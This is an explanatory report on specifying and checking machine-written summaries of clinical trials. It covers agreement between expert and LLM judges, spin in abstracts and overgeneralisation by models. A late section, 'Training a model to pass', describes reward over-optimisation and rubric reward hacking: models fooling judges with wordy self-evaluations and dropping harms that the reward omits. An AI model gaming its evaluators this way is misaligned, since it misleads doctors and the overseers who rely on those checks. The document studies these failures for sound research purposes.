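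The guarantee makes the summaries long. Kuwahara and colleagues tested it on transcripts of company earnings calls, in which experts had marked about 10% of sentences as important. They aimed for 80% of summaries to keep at least 80% of those sentences. Even with the best scoring model, the method could remove only 37% of the text on average.

When a language model wrote its own summaries and was told to keep the same share of important content, the summaries were much shorter, but only 55% to 70% of them met the standard. Having a model rewrite the extracted sentences worked better, but no theorem covers the rewritten text. An 80-word summary for a doctor would nearly always need such rewriting.

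### What the 90% means

The 90% is an average over records like those in the calibration set, so it is much weaker than the "for every x" statement. The system could be wrong about every trial that stopped early, as long as such trials fit within the 10% allowance. If the system starts receiving a new kind of trial, even the average no longer applies.

It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 labelled records, the true success rate for a particular cut-off has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it will usually be between 84% and 96%.

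Most importantly, the guarantee is relative to the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that it holds for any definition of entailment, whether the labels come from experts, crowd workers or an automated checker. They labelled their own data because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research, but the theorem would also have held with those labels. In one of Kuwahara and colleagues' data sets, made up of doctor-patient conversations, a language model supplied the labels and marked 81% of the sentences as important.

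Kuwahara and colleagues see an advantage in this dependence. A doctor and a hospital administrator may care about different parts of a patient's notes, so each can label the same documents and get a separate cut-off. In terms of x = (t, r, n), the labels specify the reader r without describing her.

### Whether a judge is really a specification

The best argument for this view is that every specification depends on human judgement in the end. People had to decide that seL4's specification described the kernel they wanted, and the CONSORT items were chosen by vote. If a definition of a good summary would be accepted only when it matched the judgements of competent doctors, one might as well use those judgements directly. A fixed procedure, such as "at least 4 of these 5 doctors accept y after reading the record", is precise enough for theorems and measurements.

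However, people can use the seL4 specification to deduce, before anyone runs the kernel, what it will do in situations that nobody has tested, whereas a panel's approval of summary A doesn't let anyone deduce what the panel would say about the next summary. Being easy to reason about is one of Galois's five marks of a good specification, and J lacks it. The verdict may also depend on which doctors are on the panel. A majority rule still gives a definite verdict when they disagree, but its value depends on how far competent judges agree.

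The best argument against the view is that it only renames the gap. Defining a good summary as one that J accepts leaves open what J ought to accept. Clegg and colleagues ask, "who judges the judge?" Suppose J reads only the summary, not the trial record. J would probably accept B, since nothing in it suggests that harms are missing. Every theorem about J would still be true, and a system could meet its guarantee by producing summaries like B.

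Defenders can answer that tests can at least measure J's mistakes, and that nobody could run such tests on the word "important" by itself. Let J* be a slower and more careful judge, such as a panel that reads the full record without time pressure. Suppose J accepts 90% of a system's summaries, and a random sample shows that 2% of all its summaries are ones that J accepts and J* would reject. Then J* would accept at least 88%. One can also delete the reported harms from good summaries and see whether J notices.

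The 2% applies only to the kind of summaries in the sample. If developers then train the model to win J's approval, it may learn to produce summaries that J wrongly accepts, and someone would have to measure the figure again. J* is also a judge, so a critic can ask who checked it. In practice, people stop asking once they trust the judge enough. Almost any careful reader can be trusted to check whether a summary's numbers match the record, but two doctors may still disagree about whether the drug's benefits outweigh its harms, even with more time and a fuller record.

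## Whether competent judges agree on what a correct summary is

If experts who read the same trial record reach the same verdict on a summary, there is a standard that researchers could write as a formula, translate from plain English or train a model to reproduce. If the experts disagree, any S will match some of their verdicts and contradict others. Proofs of limited properties need much less agreement. Guarantees relative to a judge are of little use to a doctor who would have judged differently.

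### Measuring agreement

Suppose two doctors each accept or reject the same 100 summaries and give the same verdict on 80. Some of that agreement would occur even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of summaries on which the doctors agree, and p_e is the share expected if each accepted summaries at random, at her own acceptance rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If each doctor accepts 60% of the summaries, then by chance both would accept 36% (0.6 × 0.6) and both would reject 16% (0.4 × 0.4). So p_e is 0.52, and kappa is 0.28 / 0.48, or 0.58.

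Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the ratings. Alpha works with any number of raters, and it can count a disagreement between scores of 3 and 0 as larger than one between 3 and 2.

Both measures can be very low when nearly every summary is good, even if the doctors mostly agree. Gwet's coefficient, called AC1 for yes-or-no verdicts and AC2 for rating scales, avoids this by estimating chance agreement differently. For two doctors, it sets p_e to 2q(1 − q), where q is their average acceptance rate.

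| Both accept | Both reject | They disagree | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

The doctors agree on 80% of summaries in both rows. In the second row, they never reject the same summary, so there is no evidence there that they can agree on which summaries are bad. The batch may just have contained very few bad summaries.

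### Entailment

Logic defines the Entailed condition exactly, so it seems that judges should agree on it most. To test how far people agree in practice, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, 2019) showed raters 496 pairs of short English sentences and asked how likely the second was to be true if the first was. Raters answered on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true", and each pair had about 39 usable ratings.

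For most pairs, the ratings clustered around one value, as they would if disagreement were only noise. But for 20% of pairs, the raters formed two camps, the smaller with more than a fifth of the weight. In one example, they disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. The two-camp pattern also predicted held-back ratings, so it wasn't an accident of the sample.

In a separate test, raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with a whole paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result preliminary, partly because longer texts are more tiring to read. It is still discouraging for trial records, which are much longer than a paragraph.

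These raters were using their best judgement, whereas S requires strict entailment. In an example from *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022), the source sentence states that 58% of a hospital company's beds lie empty, and the sentence to judge repeats this but adds "said the report". The second sentence doesn't strictly follow, because the source mentions no report, but 97 of 100 people accepted it. People can therefore agree almost unanimously on a verdict that S should reject.

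Raters can disagree even when they apply a strict definition. When a speaker described squeezing about 40,000 people into what was probably a stadium, three of five raters thought it followed that the place "doesn't hold many people" and two thought the opposite. A summary that says "few patients went into hospital" when the record shows that 30 of 200 did could divide raters in the same way. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that researchers should treat such variation as an inherent feature of language and study its causes.

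### Accuracy in summaries of trials

*FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the task. Two fifth-year medical students rated machine-written, plain-language summaries of trial abstracts on a four-point scale. Their kappa was 0.80 for the description of the treatment, 0.73 for what the researchers compared it with, 0.60 for the outcomes and 0.56 for the patients, but only 0.47 for the reported findings. This version of kappa sets chance agreement at one in four, so 0.80 means the students gave the same rating about 85% of the time, and 0.47 means about 60%. The first four figures come from only 15 summaries, and the figure for findings from 75.

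The students' comments suggest one reason, which is that a rater asked about accuracy may judge importance instead. One summary said that one group received morphine and the other a steroid, but left out an anaesthetic that the patients also received. The rater still marked it as accurate because the omission "doesn't seem very important".

Raters can also disagree about where a statement came from. In *PlainQAFact* (2025), experts decided whether each of 2,740 plain-language sentences simplified something in a scientific abstract or added new material, and their kappa was 0.43. When the students in *FactPICO* both recognised a passage as an addition, they agreed much more closely on whether it was correct, with a kappa of 0.86.

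Agreement was lowest for summaries that combine several trials. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) asked two doctors to rate, from 1 to 5, how well machine-written summaries matched the conclusions of published reviews. The doctors' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.535 on a pilot set of ten reviews but 0.04 on a later set of ten. One doctor, who was also one of the researchers, scored the later summaries 1.62 points higher on average than the other did. That doctor then re-examined the larger disagreements and judged most of them reasonable.

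The most common dispute was over reviews that found no reliable evidence but suggested a possible small benefit. If a summary reported only the lack of evidence, a judge could call it a perfect match or mark it down for leaving out the possible benefit. Summary A raises the same problem, because it says the trial "does not settle whether the drug prevents hospitalisation", and a doctor might reasonably want it to add that the result leans in the drug's favour.

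### Importance

When several people summarise the same news articles, they choose different content. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau based the Pyramid method on this finding in 2004. Several people each write a summary, and someone divides the summaries into units of content. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries that include it. Typically a few units appear in most summaries and many appear in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible with the same number of units.

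Suppose four doctors summarise the invented trial. All four report the hospital admissions, three the serious adverse events, two the interval and one the symptom score. A summary with only the admissions and the symptom score would get (4 + 1) / (4 + 3), or 0.71, while one with only the admissions and the serious adverse events would get 1.

The method turns the four doctors' disagreement into weights, so nobody has to decide which doctor is right. This is sensible for news but could be dangerous for a trial, because a rare fatal side effect that only one doctor notices would get the lowest weight.

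People agree far more when they are told what to look for. In *MAPLE* (2026), annotators chose the sentences in a trial report that described each of 16 aspects, with an average kappa of 0.80. Kappa was at least 0.93 for blinding, funding and registration, but 0.44 for the comparator, because in trials of combined treatments it can be unclear which arm is the comparison. In *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), annotators who marked the outcomes in trial abstracts reached a kappa of about 0.74. Neither task required annotators to decide which aspects or outcomes to include in an 80-word summary.

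### Summaries of patients' notes

Doctors' ratings of clinical summaries show a similar pattern. Hong, Greb and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization of Narrative Clinical Data of Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, wrote 11 mock patient notes and had a person and four language models summarise each one. Two clinicians, who didn't know who had written what, scored the summaries from 0 to 3 with a detailed rubric:

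| Quality | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 |
| Relevance | 0.65 |
| Thoroughness | 0.41 |
| Fluency | 0.22 |

The figure for fluency probably overstates the disagreement, because most summaries got the top score. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* (Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which five doctors rated the language and clarity of 20 hospital discharge summaries. Their agreement was 0.02 when measured by alpha, which is close to chance, but 0.88 when measured by AC2. Nearly all the scores were high, and alpha can be low when scores vary little, even if raters mostly agree.

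That explanation works less well for thoroughness, because the scores varied more. Every error the clinicians recorded in the human-written summaries was an omission, such as not listing the drugs a patient had already tried. This was a small study of patients' notes, so the exact figures may not carry over to trials.

In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), pairs of junior doctors rated summaries of phone calls about heart-attack patients. The two doctors in a pair gave the same score 62% of the time, but the average kappa was only 0.19. Again, most scores were high.

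The instructions defined a hallucination as anything that a rater couldn't verify in the call. One caller described a confused patient with cirrhosis, and the model inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. The raters marked this as a hallucination, although the researchers considered such inferences clinically valid. In terms of S, the instructions excluded the background knowledge K, which summary A also relies on.

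### Language models as judges

Several studies report that LLM judges agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, seven physicians and several models rated clinical summaries. The best model's median score over seven runs had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians' median score (1 would be perfect). Medians remove much of the individual variation, so this doesn't show how well one run would agree with one doctor. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted AI answers to surgical patients' questions into four fixed categories and reached a kappa of 0.852 with physicians.

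Agreement depends on the criterion for models too. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* gives these kappas for answers to questions about eye care:

| Pair | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge and senior ophthalmologist | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| LLM judge and junior doctor | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| The two doctors | 0.66 | 0.57 |

On accuracy, the model agreed with each doctor better than they agreed with each other. On completeness, it agreed with them less well.

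A high coefficient can also hide a consistent bias. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, with experts on German clinical texts. On the texts that judges scored from 1 to 5, the models' overall AC2 with the experts was between 0.62 and 0.87. Yet replacing the experts with one of the best models changed 57.2% of the scores. AC2 as they calculated it treats a one-point difference as a sixteenth of the largest possible disagreement, so a judge can score a point too high almost every time and still have a high AC2. This model scored accuracy and conciseness too high and thoroughness too low. When it chose between two discharge summaries, its choice differed from the experts' 41.7% of the time.

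Small models can also miss plain errors. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025), two small models used as judges each found only two of the nine hallucinations that experts had found. The best models of late 2026 would probably find more, but they won't necessarily agree better with doctors about completeness, since the doctors themselves disagree.

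There is much less evidence about drafted clinical study reports, the long documents in which companies describe a trial to regulators. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that promotes AI testing, describes a pilot with a drafting tool from the drug company MSD. An LLM judge compared the drafted text with its sources, and people checked the passages it flagged. The testers called the judge generally reliable, but they used a single report and gave no agreement statistic. Because people reviewed only flagged passages, nobody knows how many errors the judge missed. The testers also lacked the original inputs and had to reconstruct them from the drafted report. If the draft had left out a harm, their reconstruction would probably have left it out too.

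### Judges who share a rulebook

AI companies' model specifications, which describe in English how their models should behave, can be used to test whether a long written standard helps judges agree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models of the time the complete text of OpenAI's specification and had each model judge whether each of 5,000 responses complied with it.

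Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Agreement between two judges ranged from 68% to 77% of responses, depending on the pair. If each judge had found fault at the same rate but at random, pairs would have agreed on about 52% of responses. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 for the three judges.

Zhang and colleagues checked examples of the disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the rules, not mistakes. In one case, a parent asked for a home science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 judged that the response complied because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude judged that deliberately omitting two well-established theories violated the requirement to be factually accurate. Judges could disagree in the same way over the harms missing from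 summary B.

The requests in this experiment were designed to bring values into conflict, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary requests. The researchers think the disagreements are useful because they show where a specification needs a clearer definition or another example.

### Why judges disagree

Some raters are careless. Wallace and colleagues tried three candidates with medical training and rejected two, who gave high scores even to summaries that blatantly contradicted the reference. But carelessness can't explain most of the evidence. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed raters whose answers rarely matched anyone else's, and the two camps remained. In the study of phone calls, one doctor had rated all five summaries with the worst agreement, usually giving the lower score. That doctor also wrote very thorough comments, often about missing information that could change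 a patient's treatment. Excluding that doctor might have raised kappa by removing the most careful reader.

If vague instructions were the main cause of disagreement between judges, better instructions should fix it. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts judged summaries, discussed their disagreements, and then judged again. Their agreement rose from 64% to 72% on whether statements were correct and from 78% to 86% on whether anything was missing. Chance-corrected agreement rose by about 0.11 to 0.17. These are real gains, but a good deal of disagreement remained. The two experts may also have settled on a convention that another pair wouldn't share.

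Rewriting the guidelines did less to improve agreement. *EvidenceOutcomes* revised its rules substantially, and average kappa went from 0.748 to 0.738, although the second figure comes from a different set of abstracts, so the two aren't directly comparable. Detailed rules sometimes made LLM judges worse. Pakull and colleagues found that adding them moved all six models' scores further from the experts', while examples of expert ratings helped three of the models. They suspect that a written definition overrides the meaning a model has already learned for a word such as "thorough". Rules did help four of the six models find more errors in letters to patients, a task with a more clearly defined target.

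The remaining explanation is that experts want different things from a summary. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* favours this explanation for part of the disagreement, because experts' priorities depend on their training and what they think the text is for. The dispute about hints of benefit is also consistent with this explanation. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a treatment may need the summary to include the hint, while a doctor checking for overstatement may prefer to leave it out.

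None of these studies tests this explanation directly. Researchers could test it by asking some doctors to judge summaries for a prescribing decision and others to judge them for a safety review. If purpose is the main cause of disagreement, doctors with the same task should agree much more than doctors with different tasks.

### Which conditions look specifiable

The evidence supports a different verdict for each of the five conditions in S:

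| Condition | Evidence on agreement | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | no separate measurement, but at least 0.93 for finding near-verbatim details | good, once the claims are in a fixed format |
| Entailed | from 0.80 for the treatment down to 0.47 for the findings | fair, if someone states which inferences count |
| Covers | about 0.74 for finding outcomes, 0.41 for thoroughness | fair for a fixed list, poor for "everything important" |
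| NotMisled | no direct measurement, but 0.04 in one comparison of overall conclusions | poor |
| Suits | fluency scores too uniform to interpret | good for length, unclear for the rest |

A useful S is still possible when judges disagree, even for the weaker conditions. In the worked example, both doctors accepted 50 summaries, both rejected 30, and they disagreed on 20. An S that accepted only the 50 would satisfy both doctors without settling who was right about the other 20. However, a system would have to discard some summaries that one doctor would have accepted.

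This stops working when the doctors' demands conflict, for example if one insists on the 95% interval and another rejects any summary with technical terms.

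## Whether a summary can pass every check and still mislead

Summary B passes the checks a program can make but still misleads. A partial specification is less useful the more often this happens.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, and 200 of them would mislead a doctor. If 150 of the 200 contain a wrong number or an empty harms field, the checks will stop those 150, and 50 of the remaining 850 drafts (about 6%) will mislead. If only 50 contain such a fault, 150 of the remaining 950 (about 16%) will mislead, which is not much better than the original 20%. The checks might even do harm in that case, because doctors would probably read a "checked" summary less carefully.

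### Spin in published abstracts

Researchers studied this problem in human writing well before language models could write summaries. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Boutron and colleagues examined 72 published trials whose primary outcome showed no statistically significant difference. They looked for spin, meaning any way of reporting, whatever the writer's motive, that highlights a benefit of the new treatment despite that result or distracts readers from it.

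Spin appeared in 18% of the titles, 37.5% of the abstracts' Results sections and 58.3% of their Conclusions sections. Overall, 68% of the abstracts contained spin, according to *"Spin" in wound care research*. Later reviews found it in 57% of 93 abstracts of heart trials (*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*) and 78% of 51 abstracts of children's dentistry trials (*Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*).

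Like the invented trial, all these trials had a disappointing main result, so the rate for trials in general is probably lower. The count also depends on the judgement of whoever does the counting. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* points out that it can be hard to tell a balanced account from an attempt to mislead.

Spin was more common in conclusions than in results, and the dentistry abstracts show the same pattern (39 against 23). This is a problem for the partly provable summariser because the language model's comment corresponds to the Conclusions, while the fixed lines, whose figures a proof can guarantee, correspond to the Results.

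Some of the spin in results would be easy to stop. In the dentistry abstracts, the most common method was to report improvement within one group instead of comparing the groups. Other abstracts picked one significant primary outcome or time point out of several, or stressed a significant secondary outcome, as B does. A program that required the comparison between groups for every registered primary outcome would catch much of this, but it would not check the conclusions.

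Spin also changes what experts believe. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), researchers randomly gave 300 clinicians either a published cancer abstract with spin or a version rewritten without it. Those who read the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is modest and its size is uncertain. These clinicians also rated the trial as less rigorous, so some may have noticed a problem.

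The clinicians had all run trials, written about them or reviewed grants, so they were unusually well prepared. Patients and caregivers seem easier to sway. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, they rated a treatment's benefit at 7.2 on average after a news story about a late-stage randomised trial with spin, and 4.9 after a story without it.

### How language models read spin

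One pair of abstracts from the 2014 experiment describes a breast cancer trial with 400 patients. Treatment A "was as effective as" its comparator in the original abstract, but "not more effective" in the rewritten version. Both abstracts give a hazard ratio (a comparison of how quickly the disease progressed) of 0.92, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.14, so a check on the numbers would give the same result for each.

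In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 30 such pairs to 22 language models and asked them the same question the clinicians had answered. Spin raised the models' ratings of benefit by 3.38 points on average, nearly five times its effect on the clinicians, and it affected every model more than it affected the clinicians. The models' ratings may have depended mostly on the conclusion and little on the figures, since the rewritten abstracts end with a plain statement that the treatment was not more effective.

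The same models then wrote plain-language summaries of the abstracts. Three models rated the treatments' benefit using only these summaries, and their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the abstract contained spin. No patients read the summaries, so the experiment doesn't measure how the summaries affect patients. But a summary that is faithful to a spun abstract will usually repeat the spin, and it would pass a perfect entailment check against that abstract. This is a good reason to write summaries from the trial record and check them against it instead.

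Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. Their average accuracy was 67%, against 50% for guessing, and the best model reached 97%. When Yun and colleagues had the models look for spin before rating the treatment, the effect of spin on the ratings fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. A second test used 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, with neutral versions written by a language model. The initial effect of spin was smaller in this test, at 1.99 points, and the same instruction helped less.

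All 22 models are now old. Newer models may resist spin better, but there is recent evidence that they still overstate what a source shows.

### Claims that are broader than the trial

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a broader claim than its source. Applied to the invented trial, these would be:

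| Change | What the record supports | Broader version |
|---|---|---|
| From particular patients to a whole category | 30 of 200 patients on the drug went into hospital, against 40 on placebo | Patients who take the drug are less likely to go into hospital |
| From past to present tense | The drug did not significantly reduce admissions | The drug does not significantly reduce admissions |
| From description to advice | Symptom scores improved more on the drug | Doctors should consider the drug for symptom relief |

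Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim of this kind. With a simple request for a summary, such claims appeared in 31 summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 by DeepSeek, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by Llama 3.3 70B. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Setting the temperature (the randomness of the output) to zero cut the odds by 76%.

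One summary called a diabetes drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original abstract reported only that two doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks.

These counts don't measure how many summaries were misleading. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim, and they counted a summary even if it only changed "was associated" to "is associated". On the other hand, B would probably pass all three tests, because it describes particular patients in the past tense and gives no advice.

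A strict version of Entailed would reject most of the broad claims, but the result may depend on how the person or model applying it interprets each sentence. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general statements differently, and that chatbots may summarise findings in terms that scientists would consider too broad. Developers could at least enforce the past tense automatically, as Peters and Chin-Yee suggest.

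The evidence on current models concerns research papers rather than clinical trials. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether research questions from newly accepted conference papers had already been studied. The questions were still open, given the information available to the models. In 43 responses, a model described an earlier paper as having answered the question or come close, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When the same models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 incorrect descriptions.

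Zyskind also had the models give their verdict first. The opening then matched their separate judgement 91% of the time, but the share of answers that made it clear the question was open rose only from 52% to 63%, because the sentences that followed still made it sound partly answered. A check of the opening sentence would have passed many answers that left the wrong impression.

### Counting errors in machine-written trial summaries

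In Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, three language models summarised 200 completed trials from the American trial register. Each model wrote for healthcare providers, for patients and for the insurers and other bodies that pay for treatment, which made 1,800 summaries. One person then marked 51 outputs on six qualities, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Besides outcome coverage and the reporting of risks, these were:

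| Quality | Average mark |
|---|---|
| No unsupported claims | 1.55 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.29 |
| No selective reporting | 2.71 |
| Statistical integrity | 2.73 |

This is encouraging for defenders of partial checks. The worst fault was adding claims that the record doesn't support, which a good entailment check would catch, and selective reporting was much less serious. But one person's marks for 51 outputs are weak evidence, and a reader looking for false statements may overlook misleading emphasis.

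The study's automatic check worked poorly. A small model estimated the probability that the record entailed each sentence, but its average scores had almost no correlation with the human marks for unsupported claims (−0.058). Williams suggests that a plausible invention gets a normal score because it doesn't contradict the record. But an entailment score should be low for any claim the record doesn't support, even one it doesn't contradict. A likelier explanation is that the checker also gave low scores to supported sentences, since the average probability was only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on which model had written the summary.

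The checker also estimated how far each summary contradicted the record. This score did correlate with the marks for selective reporting, but apparently in the wrong direction. By Williams's definitions of the two scales, summaries with more apparent contradictions got better marks for balance.

Williams then gave the models ten related research abstracts for each trial. The share of sentences that the checker accepted rose by 0.013, which is about one more accepted sentence for every eight summaries of ten sentences. The p-value was below 0.0001 because a comparison of 1,800 pairs can detect very small differences. "Retrieval significantly improved faithfulness (p < 0.0001)" would be a true summary of this experiment, but it would lead most readers to overrate the method.

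A study of a newsletter for hospital doctors reports much lower error rates. In Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, one reviewer compared 30 machine-written summaries with the published abstracts on seven facts: the sample size, patients, treatment, comparator, primary outcome, blinding and use of a placebo. The reviewer found two errors about the comparator, one about the sample size and one about the primary outcome, so the error rates ranged from 0 to 6.7%. (With no errors in 30 summaries, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, because 0.905^30 is about 0.05.)

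The method could not detect the faults in B. If a summary left out one of the seven facts, the reviewer recorded "not applicable" instead of an error, and the seven facts did not include harms or effect sizes. Spin from the abstract would also have counted as accurate. An earlier test of the newsletter, mostly with older models, did count missing facts, and the sample size was missing or wrong in about 15% of 96 summaries.

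In a survey, 42 of 43 subscribers agreed that the summaries included the key information. But people who read only the summaries can't easily notice omissions. A clinician reads every summary before the newsletter publishes it, which is a better safeguard than either test.

### Omissions in hospital summaries

Doctors who know the source notice omissions more often than inventions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten physicians who tried a tool that summarises patients' notes and commented on 147 summaries. They reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other errors only 5 times. In one serious error, the summary described a patient's heart-valve disease as moderate when the notes described it as severe.

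The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could read only a few notes at a time, a limit that physicians complained about separately in 27 comments. A current model could read far more, but some of the missing facts were in notes that the tool had summarised, such as that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant. Kahl and colleagues suspect that using a single standard prompt contributed to the omissions, because emergency physicians and family doctors look for different things.

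The 46 reports are probably an undercount, because physicians could report only the omissions they noticed. They also concern patients' notes, which are longer and messier than a trial record. If trial summaries fail in the same way, a check for false statements will miss most of their faults, and Covers will matter more than Entailed.

### When the wording changes

An entailment checker has to judge a statement by its meaning, even when a true statement uses new words or a false one uses familiar words. In 2024, many teams tested their systems on statements about 1,000 breast cancer trials, some of which the organisers had reworded or altered. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues, 2024) describes one typical entry. The model did well on contradictions, with an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 at best). It scored 0.69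 on paraphrases, and it changed its verdict on about 30% of statements when they were reworded without changing their meaning.

The model made odder mistakes with numbers. When a record gave a treatment cycle of 21 days, the model accepted statements that the cycle lasted 28, 30 or 31 days but rejected other nearby numbers. It seems to have treated all three as "a month".

This was a small model, and today's best ones are surely better. But any checker that tends to flag new wording favours summaries that copy the source. If the source is a published abstract with spin in its conclusion, the copied conclusion is the sentence most likely to pass.

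In a newer test, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues used a model to alter 1,076 facts from cancer summaries in three ways, ranging from subtle changes to outright contradictions (*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, 2026). Checkers rejected most of the contradictions but accepted more of the subtle changes. Spin depends on subtle changes, such as replacing "not more effective" with "as effective as".

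### Training a model to pass

Training a model to pass a check can make the check less informative, and none of the summaries described so far came from a model trained that way. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a language model to score well on it. At first, people liked the summaries better. With further training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries less. Researchers call this over-optimisation. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, using a second reward model in place of people's judgements.

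A theorem describes what happens to anything that the reward leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an outcome by a list of attributes, s₁, s₂ and so on, where attribute k can't fall below a minimum b_k. The reward depends on only some of them. They assume that:

- the reward is continuous, and rises whenever one of the attributes it counts rises
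- the attributes compete for limited resources, so lowering one makes room to raise another
- the optimisation settles at some outcome s*

Then s*_k = b_k for every attribute k that the reward leaves out. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes. This would increase the reward, so the optimisation could not have stopped there.

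In an 80-word summary, reporting harms leaves fewer words for admissions and symptoms. If the reward counts only how much the summary tells the doctor about admissions and symptoms, summary A would score higher by using its words about harms for those outcomes instead, so training will remove the harms. When space is short, the reward therefore encourages this omission rather than just failing to penalise it.

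A check that covers only part of the information about harms changes the minimum that the summary must include. If the system must print the number of patients with serious adverse events in each group, the minimum is the shortest line that passes. The theorem predicts that the summary will include that line and nothing more about harms, even if some of the events were fatal.

The assumptions fit summaries only roughly. A rubric criterion usually gives full marks once the text meets it, so the reward stops rising, and a model whose summary is within its length limit gains no reward by cutting anything. In practice, training also tends to stop before it converges. The theorem also doesn't quantify the loss, which depends on how important the omitted attribute was. Leaving out the colour of the pill, for example, would matter little.

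### Rubrics and LLM judges under pressure

A rubric can count harms, importance and tone, so it leaves out less than a check on numbers does. Its weak point is the judge that applies it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The judge's bias might favour long answers, flattery or claims of high quality within the text. Suppose a careful draft has a quality of 8 and gains nothing from the bias, while a second draft has a quality of 5 but gains 4 points from its confident tone. The judge therefore scores the second draft higher, by 9 to 8. Training rewards whatever raises the total score, so the points gained from bias can grow while quality stays the same or falls.

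Researchers have seen models game such checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites models that learned to fool the judge by adding wordy evaluations of their own answers. *RubricArmor* cites others that met a rubric's literal requirements while their answers got worse overall.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) comes closest to trial summaries because it trained models on medical and scientific rubrics. A stronger judge also graded the answers, and its scores showed that the models had learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step made this harder, and hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. The stronger judge's scores rose by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. These gains were small and came from small models. The stronger judge was also a language model, so its scores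 would not have revealed any bias the two judges shared.

Developers of a summariser should keep some checks out of training. If they train a model on a rule such as "report the harms before the comment", its summaries will follow the rule, but following it will no longer show that the model treats harms fairly. A rule that a program enforces by printing the required line itself doesn't have this weakness, because the model can't affect whether the rule is met.

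### The case for partial checks

Defenders of partial checks can accept these limits and still argue that if a program guarantees the figures, reviewers can concentrate on emphasis and wording. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* supports this division of labour. It found that models were highly accurate at limited tasks that people could verify, such as extracting data and finding errors, but unreliable at writing a whole treatment guideline.

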